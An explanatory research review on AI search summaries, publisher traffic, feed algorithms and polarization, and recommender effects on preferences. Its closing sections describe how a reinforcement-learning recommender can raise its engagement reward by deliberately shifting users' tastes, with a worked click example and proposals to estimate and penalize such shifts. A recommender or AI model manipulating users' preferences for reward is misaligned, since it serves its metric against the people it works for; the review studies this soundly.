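Most people say they check AI output or click on its links at least some of the time. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links in them,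 and another 37% said they sometimes did.

These claims are hard to reconcile with the browsing records. If the people who say they "always or often" click did so only one time in five, and nobody else ever clicked, the click rate would still be more than 6%, assuming everyone saw the same number of summaries. Pew found a rate of 1%. Pew may have missed some clicks because it could match only up to three cited links per summary. People can also check an answer by searching again or scrolling down to the ordinary results. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how often they open the sources.

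Direct observation also suggests that users rarely check references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with ChatGPT, whose references got the most attention, the students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, but they were explicitly told to assess accuracy. Ordinary users aren't, so they may check references even less.

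Averages can also hide large differences in how often people check answers. In an experiment with six questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted websites other than the chatbot's links for every question, while 63 never did. Checking seems to be partly a personal habit. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted to see sources but sometimes found opening them too much effort. Some suggested showing the relevant passage next to the answer, which would make checking easier without sending anyone to another website.

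People may click through to news sources for different reasons depending on the system. According to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 51% of those who click through from chatbots do so for more detail, compared with 59% of those who click through from search engines. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

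People can be satisfied with a summary and still be harmed by not checking it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people's confidence in their answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 and barely differed between conditions, which suggests that they struggled to notice when the AI was wrong. Failing to check a wrong summary is a form of overreliance, and the person may never find out that it was wrong. The evidence probably supports both explanations of the missing clicks, that summaries satisfy many simple needs and that people check less than they say they do.

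### The pages behind the summary

Search summaries draw on web pages, and many of their publishers depend on visits for advertising income and new subscribers. When a search engine keeps readers on its own page, publishers may therefore produce less material for its future answers. This feedback loop is much slower than the ones inside a feed, because existing pages remain available after the income from them falls.

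Suppose a running magazine can commission a guide to knee pain for £1,000 and earns 2p per visit. Without an AI Overview, it expects the guide to get 60,000 visits from Google over its lifetime, worth £1,200, so it commissions the guide. If an Overview reduces those visits by 39.8%, the guide would earn about £722 and the magazine would lose money. Runners who search for knee pain would still get a good summary at first, because it can draw on older guides. The summaries would get worse years later, once treatments have changed and nobody has paid to update the guides.

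Google may also lose some of its own evidence about which pages are best, because Overviews make searches without a click more common.

Some publishers report large traffic losses. Ziff Davis, a large media company, said its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 89% figure is a worst case, and a study for a British publishers' association found an average fall of 7.1% in referrals (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*).

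None of these figures isolates the effect of Overviews, because visits can also fall when Google changes its ranking, readers move to chatbots or a publisher's subjects become less popular. The experiment shows that Overviews reduce clicks, but it didn't measure publishers' income or whether they produced fewer pages. The later steps of the loop are economically plausible but still need testing.

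On December 1, 2026, Google added clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console, its free reporting tool for website owners (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) found that this wasn't true of most sites he checked, though he says they aren't a fair sample. He also points out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. Measuring that requires knowing how many people would have visited a site without the Overview, which is what the browser extension measured.

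Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Overviews. A publisher that opts out alone may gain little, because Google can still write an Overview from other sites, and readers who are satisfied with it won't scroll down to the publisher's link. Staying in may not help much either, since Agarwal and Sen found that links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. If most good publishers opted out together, Google's answers could get worse, which would give it a stronger reason to pay them. Large publishers can negotiate payments more easily than small ones, and the money wouldn't replace the subscribers and regular readers that publishers used to gain from visits.

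## Do feeds lead people to partisan content or change their politics?

Unlike search engines, feeds pick political posts and videos for people who haven't asked for any, and critics have long suspected that this pulls people towards the extremes. On YouTube and Google, people's own choices seem to explain most of the partisan content they end up with. It is less clear whether feeds change what people think. Most experiments have found little or no effect on political attitudes. But turning on X's feed algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative, and two research teams made people slightly less hostile to the other party by re-ranking their feeds.

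### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims that critics make about recommenders. One is that a recommender puts people in a "filter bubble", where they mostly see content like what they have already chosen. The other is that it leads them down a "rabbit hole", where the content also becomes more extreme over time. For example, a feed that showed a conservative the same mild conservative commentators for ten years would create a filter bubble but not a rabbit hole.

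Researchers can't tell from viewing records alone whether feeds lead people to partisan content or change their politics. If a man watches far-right videos every evening, YouTube may have introduced him to them, or he may have gone looking for them. The records also leave out the videos that YouTube offered and he ignored. Researchers can send scripted accounts to click on recommendations, but they don't know what a real person would have watched instead.

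Partly for this reason, earlier studies of YouTube reached different conclusions. The review by Liu and colleagues describes one that used 100,000 scripted accounts and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme videos. In another, real people logged in to their own accounts and clicked recommendations according to a fixed rule. The recommendations matched their politics only modestly and leaned centre-right for everyone, including liberals.

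### Copying a real viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their bots first copied a real person's viewing and then followed YouTube's recommendations.

The viewing histories came from a panel of Americans. The media company Nielsen recorded their desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers picked 125 histories of 120 videos each, of which 93 contained a lot of far-right content and 32 were almost entirely centrist. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the available histories, so a random sample would have contained hardly any.

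For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same record for all of them. Then they did different things for another 60 videos:

- One kept watching what the real person had watched next.
- One always clicked on the top video in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

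On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real viewer's. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewing history. Each far-right video among the first 60 was associated with a gap 0.002 to 0.003 wider, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos is 0.08. Thirty such videos would correspond to a gap 0.06 to 0.09 wider, or roughly one standard deviation.

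The gap between viewer and bot didn't change over the 60 steps, which is evidence against a rabbit hole, at least within that many steps. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for far-left viewers, and for bots that subscribed to the viewer's favourite channels.

They also looked at binges. Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards, which could mean that recommendations were leading them there. But bots that watched the same videos and then followed recommendations moved on to less partisan videos than the real viewers did. The binges were probably a sign that the viewers' interests had already changed.

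YouTube may still play a part despite these results. A bot that clicks at random measures the average recommendation, but people don't click at random. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. The bot will pick one of them 10% of the time, but someone who wants them can pick one every time, and the sidebar has made them easy to find. YouTube had also recommended some of the videos in the real person's history, and years of earlier recommendations may have influenced their taste. So we know the recommendations were milder than what partisan viewers chose, but not what those viewers would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

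The experiment also took place in early 2023, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content. Its results don't show whether critics were right about YouTube before that change.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested what happens when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Bots copied 44 far-right histories for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's history.

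After a bot watched about 30 centrist videos, its sidebar recommendations looked like those for someone who had never watched far-right content, whether it had started with 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adapted more slowly. Its average recommendation was roughly neutral after about 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and they kept appearing for longer if the bot had started with 120 far-right videos.

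At five videos a day, 30 videos take six days and 90 take eighteen. That delay could annoy someone who wants to leave a subject behind, but it doesn't seem to trap them. Real people may take longer, because the bots switched completely and never went back to far-right videos. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to viewing at a normal pace.

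Newer recommenders could behave differently. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models re-rank the YouTube sidebar recommendations recorded for 97 people's viewing histories to suit each person. The new lists matched people's interests better but had a narrower range of political views near the top. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. When the researchers added instructions to broaden the range of views and demote this content, all three models ranked it much lower, and the lists still matched people's interests better than YouTube's own order did. The results suggest that a few lines of instructions could greatly change what such a system recommends, though nobody watched videos from these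 lists.

### The news Google shows and the news people read

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, made a similar comparison for search. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers followed and which websites they visited overall. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2023, covers 275 people from 2018 and 418 from 2020, according to Northeastern University. The figures below come from the preprint, which had slightly larger samples.

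Each news site got a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in average scores between strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

| News measured | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Robertson and colleagues compare the 2020 gap in Google's results to the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, and the 2020 gap in people's overall reading to the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Google was therefore showing the two sides fairly similar news, and the larger gap in what they read came from their own choices.

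Similarly, strong Republicans generally visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats did, but Google didn't show them more of it. Most people rarely visited such sites, and about 12% of participants made 90% of the visits.

People partly caused even the small gap in what Google showed them. The gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' queries and for characteristics such as age. As the caffeine experiments showed, the wording of a search can determine which side of a question someone reads about.

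This study predates AI Overviews. In 2020, people who wanted news had to pick a link, and much of the partisan gap appeared in which links they picked. If people read only a summary, Google makes more of that choice for them. That could narrow the gap between partisans, but any slant in the summaries would also matter more.

### Slanted recommendations for 23 minutes

A feed could still change people's opinions without showing them more extreme content than they would choose. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

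In the first three, liberals began with a liberal video, conservatives with a conservative one, and moderates with one or the other at random. After each video, participants chose the next one from a list of four. A random subset of participants got slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other. The rest got balanced lists, with two of each. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes, and then answered questions about the policy and the political parties.

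With slanted lists, liberals chose liberal videos more often (by 6 percentage points) and conservatives chose conservative ones more often (by 12 points). But nearly all the effects on opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted lists made opinions more conservative there, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

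The treatment was weaker than it sounds because the slanted lists didn't change much of what people watched. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of one video. Videos on this website could persuade people, since changing the opening video affected moderates' opinions by two or three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the experiments could reliably detect.

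In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme series didn't make people's views more extreme, according to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers had to build this "rabbit hole" themselves because they hadn't found one on YouTube, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

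Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research. The median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the past decade was 101 seconds. That is a fair defence of the method, but critics of YouTube worry about years of viewing. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

### Turning the algorithm off in 2020

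Meta allowed a much longer test on its own platforms. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, while others kept the usual algorithm. One of their hypotheses was that the chronological feed would reduce polarization on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

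People's feeds changed substantially. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the experiment found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

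Some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. More untrustworthy news might make people angrier at the other party, while less incivility might make them calmer. A chronological feed changes several things at once, so a null result doesn't show that each change was harmless.

In other experiments from that election, researchers showed some people fewer reshared posts and others less content from like-minded sources. These changes also had no effect on polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates, in a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

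Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) covered the first of these studies, but its headline overstates the findings. The chronological-feed experiment tested what happens when people who have used the algorithm for years stop using it for three months. It did not test how those years of use had already affected them.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents, made a related criticism (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She argued that by autumn 2020 many users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed. Facebook also had some of its strictest election safeguards in place. If the safeguards had already removed the worst content from both feeds, they would have differed less than at other times.

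### Turning it on and off on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching in either direction between X's algorithmic feed ("For you") and its chronological one ("Following"). In summer 2023, when users could choose between the two, the researchers paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of them, chosen at random, and 4,965 people finished the study. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, so they mostly had to trust participants to stay on the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so most or all of the time.

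Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table compares each of these groups with similar people who kept their old feed, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
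| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the changes in the middle column were statistically significant, and none in the last column were. Across all the questions about policies and current events combined, turning the algorithm on made people's opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. It didn't affect which party people identified with or their affective polarization.

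The part of the experiment that tested turning the algorithm off had about three times as many people as the part that tested turning it on, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. For Republican priorities, the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 1.2 points, so turning the algorithm off didn't undo the effect of turning it on.

### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept seeing the same accounts. They used a browser extension to compare the chronological and algorithmic feeds for the same users. News organisations produced 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists produced 21.5% and 27.3%. The algorithmic feed also showed somewhat more conservative posts.

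People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Because the chronological feed consists of posts from accounts they follow, it would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who hadn't switched.

Suppose the algorithm shows a user an activist's posts in June and she follows him. If she turns the algorithm off in July, his posts will still appear in her feed. An experiment that starts in July would find that the algorithm makes little difference to what she sees from him, even though she found him only because of it. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where people had already been using the algorithm for years.

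The evidence for this explanation comes from two different groups. Turning the algorithm on led people in one group to follow new accounts, and turning it off didn't lead people in the other to unfollow accounts. The researchers didn't turn it on and then off for the same people, which would have been a more direct test. They also had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people who started on the chronological feed.

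The other limitation is that people on the chronological feed in 2023 had deliberately switched away from the default. They were slightly older and better educated than other participants, and they used X more often, especially for news. The results stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for such differences. But people who want more control over their feed may also react differently when they lose that control, and adjusting for age or education would not account for this.

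Many people want a chronological feed, though. In YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest social media users leaned towards algorithmic feeds.

The effect also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely changing. Yet conservative content made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw with the algorithm on, compared with 5.4% with it off. This fits the finding by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues that X promotes posts at odds with users' values. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that this mismatch is worse for left-leaning users.

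All of this describes X in summer 2023. The company has since replaced its algorithm, and another platform's algorithm might promote the left, both sides or neither.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can change one kind of post in a feed and leave the rest alone, rather than switching the whole algorithm on or off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this with 1,256 X users during the American election campaign in summer 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about 10.6% of what people saw.

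The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed people's feeds only in the last seven. There were two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

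At the end of the experiment, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

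About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are rough, and the margin of error for the first runs from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The two changes also had effects of almost the same size, which is odd because one moved about 85 posts a day down the feed and the other added 11. The added posts may have been particularly effective because they matched the reader's views, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

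### Five new rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the ordinary rankings, and everyone else got one of five new ones. One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, much as MySky's "constructive" slider does. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from trustworthy sources, posts that both parties would find valuable, or posts that break political stereotypes.

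Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about one percentile for the average person. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties fell by 1.5 degrees because they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

This result isn't very secure on its own, because the researchers had ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, as did the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which makes a real effect more likely. The largest estimates were for the ranking that added news (0.044 standard deviations) and the one that also moved insults down (0.042).

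With the new rankings, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. This suggests that making a feed less divisive doesn't always reduce engagement. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news and breaking stereotypes had the largest negative effects, perhaps because political news is often unpleasant to read. The new rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

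Both teams compare their results with the long-term rise in polarization in the United States, which Stray and colleagues put at about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of change. The comparison is correct, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it is. For a person who rated their own party at 75 degrees and the other at 20, the gap would shrink from 55 degrees to 53.5.

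### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Almost none |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | Seven weeks | More conservative opinions, same feelings about parties |
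| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added, X | Seven days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, three platforms | Six months | Slightly less affective polarization |

What the researchers changed matters more than how long the experiment ran, since a week of re-ranking had an effect and three months of chronological feeds didn't. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all the hostile posts and little else, whereas a chronological feed makes some things better and others worse.

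People's starting point also matters, at least on X. Nobody has published a similar test on Facebook with people who had never used its algorithm, and by now it would be hard to find enough of them. So we can't tell whether the null results from 2020 mean that Facebook's algorithm never affected people's politics or that it had already affected them.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they carry. Roughly half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, which gave the algorithm more chances to influence users' politics than it would have in a feed full of family photographs and recipes.

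Studies may also disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. People's opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are easier to change than their party, which many have supported for decades. A measure of polarization can also miss a change that affects both sides equally. If a liberal scores 20 on a 100-point scale of conservatism and a conservative scores 80, and a feed raises both scores by 5, they are still 60 points apart.

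### From a small average to an election

An average effect doesn't show how many people changed. An average of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees, or that 5% of people moved by 30 degrees and nobody else moved. A large effect on a few people could matter more for something like political violence.

It is also unclear whom the X result applies to. If only people who choose a chronological feed react to the algorithm this way, turning it on for all of them would raise the average across all participants by about 0.24 × 4.7 = 1.1 points. If everyone reacts this way when they first use the algorithm, most users have already had the full effect and the experiment couldn't detect it. Multiplying the seven-week effect by seven would not give a reliable yearly estimate, because the effect may level off or fade.

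Changes in opinion also don't translate directly into votes. Someone who becomes more worried about immigration may already have planned to vote Republican. The people whose opinions changed while they used X didn't change their party.

Very small effects on votes can still decide an election. Suppose a platform reaches 20% of voters and its algorithm switches the vote of 1 in 200 of them, always from party A to party B. That is only 0.1% of all voters, but each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin between them changes by 0.2 points. This would decide only a few very close elections. A simple experiment would need about 157,000 of the platform's users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. None of the experiments above was nearly that large, so their failure to find an effect on attitudes doesn't rule out an effect this small on votes. Their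 results do make it implausible that these algorithms were rapidly transforming the politics of most people who used them.

### What posters learn from the ranking

Another limitation of all these experiments is that they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people also learn from rankings what to post. Suppose a politician gets 1,000 likes when she explains a tax policy and 5,000 when she insults an opponent, because the algorithm shows the insult to more people. She will probably write more insults, and her followers on the chronological feed will see them too. An experiment that compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds would miss this effect because it reaches both groups.

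Milli and colleagues make the same point about the 2020 experiments, and it also applies to attempts to improve feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the new rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because journalists and politicians would adapt and less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. The browser extension also didn't reach people's phones, where most social media use happens.

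These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but nobody has measured it. Posters might also find ways to make hostile content look constructive to the software, just as they have adapted to other ranking rules. To measure the effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other, leave it unchanged in others, and track both what people post and what they think. These communities would resemble the separate worlds of the Music Lab, except that politicians and journalists with national audiences would post to all of them.

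## Can a recommender change the preferences it is meant to serve?

Turning on X's algorithm changed some people's political opinions. Recommenders might also change people's tastes, so that after a year of recommendations someone enjoys different music or videos. That would be awkward for a company that tries to give people what they want, because its system could succeed by changing their preferences.

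Experiments clearly show that a displayed prediction changes how much people say they like a film or a song. The evidence that recommenders change the tastes themselves is much weaker, and a lot of the research on that question is theoretical.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose the runner watched one ultramarathon video a week in January and watches ten a week in June, and she now gives them higher ratings too. Her taste may have changed, but her records could also have other explanations:

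| Explanation | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed menu | The feed offers her more of these videos | She goes back to one a week when she gets the January selection again |
| New information | She found out that such videos are better than she thought | Her expectations of videos she hasn't seen have risen, but she enjoys each video as much as she would have in January |
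| Changed report | She gives higher ratings because the app displays high predictions | Her ratings fall when the app hides the predictions |
| Changed taste | She enjoys the same videos more than she would have | She still prefers them months later, compared with similar people who had a different feed but now have the same menu and information and see no predictions |

The last test needs a comparison group because tastes also change without a recommender. Even with a comparison group, information and taste can be hard to separate. If she has learned enough about pacing to follow a long race, she may enjoy the same video more, which could count as either better information or a change in taste. A preference shift also differs from the conflict in the crisps example, where someone's two sets of wants can stay the same for years.

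*The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment on the film website MovieLens designed to separate the first two explanations. The researchers randomized at the level of individual films for each user, and asked people what they expected of films they hadn't seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) reports that recommendations changed these expectations, which shouldn't have happened if recommendations only made films easier to find. It also reports that people's expectations predicted what they went on to watch. Recommendations can therefore change what people choose by informing them, without changing their tastes.

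### Ratings that pull other ratings

The third explanation has the best experimental support. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, they moved towards it. They had watched the films long before, so the number could only have affected how they remembered or reported their enjoyment.

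In the first experiment in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), 206 people watched the same sitcom episode for the first time and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender, but the researchers had set it at random to 1.5 or 4.5. Among people who saw the rating before watching, those shown 1.5 gave the episode 2.78 on average and those shown 4.5 gave it 3.48. People shown no rating gave it 3.22.

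The number had about the same effect when it appeared after the episode (2.88 against 3.43). By then it could not change how much people had enjoyed watching, so it probably influenced them as they decided on a rating. People also took account of where the number came from. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and could have been due to chance.

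The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Some saw its actual prediction for a programme, and others saw a number 1.5 points higher or lower. Ratings were 0.40 points above the actual prediction among people shown the higher number and 0.12 below it among those shown the lower one. On average, people who saw the actual prediction gave about the same ratings as people who saw none.

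In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predictions of their ratings, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. Each point of change in the prediction moved people's ratings by an average of 0.35 points. People gave similar weight to an algorithm's advice when they ranked songs, so they may have treated the predictions as a second opinion on how much they enjoyed the jokes.

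The same researchers later found that ratings affect what people will pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments in which people put a price on digital songs. Random ratings changed these prices, and so did real predictions that the researchers had altered. The effect remained even when people had to listen to a sample just before naming a price, so they weren't relying on the ratings only because they hadn't heard the song.

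Published summaries differ slightly on the size of this effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, which Low (2018) reposted, reports 12% to 17% for each extra star, based on 169 students in total. The Carlson School of Management reports 10% to 15% for what appear to be the same experiments.

The journal article *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) also reports the television and joke experiments. They show that recommenders can change the preferences people report, but they don't show a lasting change in taste. Viewers rated each episode straight after watching it, and the study didn't test whether those shown a high rating liked the programme more a month later.

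### How pulled ratings mislead the company

In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out that companies use people's ratings both to measure how accurate their predictions were and to train the next model. Both uses assume that the prediction didn't affect the rating.

Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If her rating moves 0.35 stars for each star of difference, she gives the film 3.35. The company then measures an error of 0.65 instead of 1, underestimating the system's error by about a third. If it next shows an identical viewer a prediction of 3.35, he gives the film about 3.12, and a third viewer shown 3.12 gives it about 3.04. A single mistake therefore fades as long as new people keep rating the film and the company relies on the newest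 ratings.

A repeated distortion persists. Suppose a shop always adds half a star to the predictions for films it wants to sell, and retrains its model on the ratings that follow. For the same film, the displayed prediction settles at about 3.77 and people's ratings at about 3.27. The exaggeration has grown from half a star to more than three-quarters of a star, and the shop's records now overstate how much people like the film.

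Companies could hide the prediction when they ask for a rating, but people may have already seen it when they chose the film, and the sitcom experiment suggests that seeing it then is enough to affect their rating. Displaying the prediction differently might help a little. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven ways of showing it in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, and none fully removed its effect on people's ratings.

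### Ten days of clicks

Showing people predicted ratings can pull their own ratings toward the predictions as a side effect. A recommender could also change people's preferences because doing so raises its reward. This can happen when a company trains the system to maximize engagement over a long period, usually with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher total reward.

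Suppose a feed that serves the runner's present taste gets 0.6 clicks a day, or 6 clicks in ten days. If it instead spends the first two days showing her videos she likes less, it gets only 0.4 clicks a day, but her taste shifts and she clicks 0.8 times a day for the remaining eight days. The total is 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.2 clicks, so training on the ten-day total would favour changing her taste.

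A recommender can change users' tastes without anyone at the company intending it, and the software doesn't need an explicit representation of taste. It only has to try different sequences of videos and keep those followed by more clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why some tastes might be more useful to a system than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, or people who hold them strongly may click more.

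Whether a recommender gains by changing someone's taste depends on how long a period its reward covers. In the example, the strategy that changes her taste takes four days to catch up, when both strategies have earned 2.4 clicks, so a system trained on three-day totals would not change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result for people who can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy changes the person.

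Companies still have reasons to reward more than the next click. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes people trust the feed less later. A system that optimizes over a longer period may avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. Optimizing for the next click can also change people by accident, as in the model where each click raises a person's interest.

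### Putting a price on the shift

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate these shifts before releasing a recommender. A company would first train a model on past records to infer each person's tastes from their history and use those tastes to predict their next choice. To estimate how tastes would develop, it would then run the new recommender on simulated people, adding each simulated choice to their history before predicting the next one.

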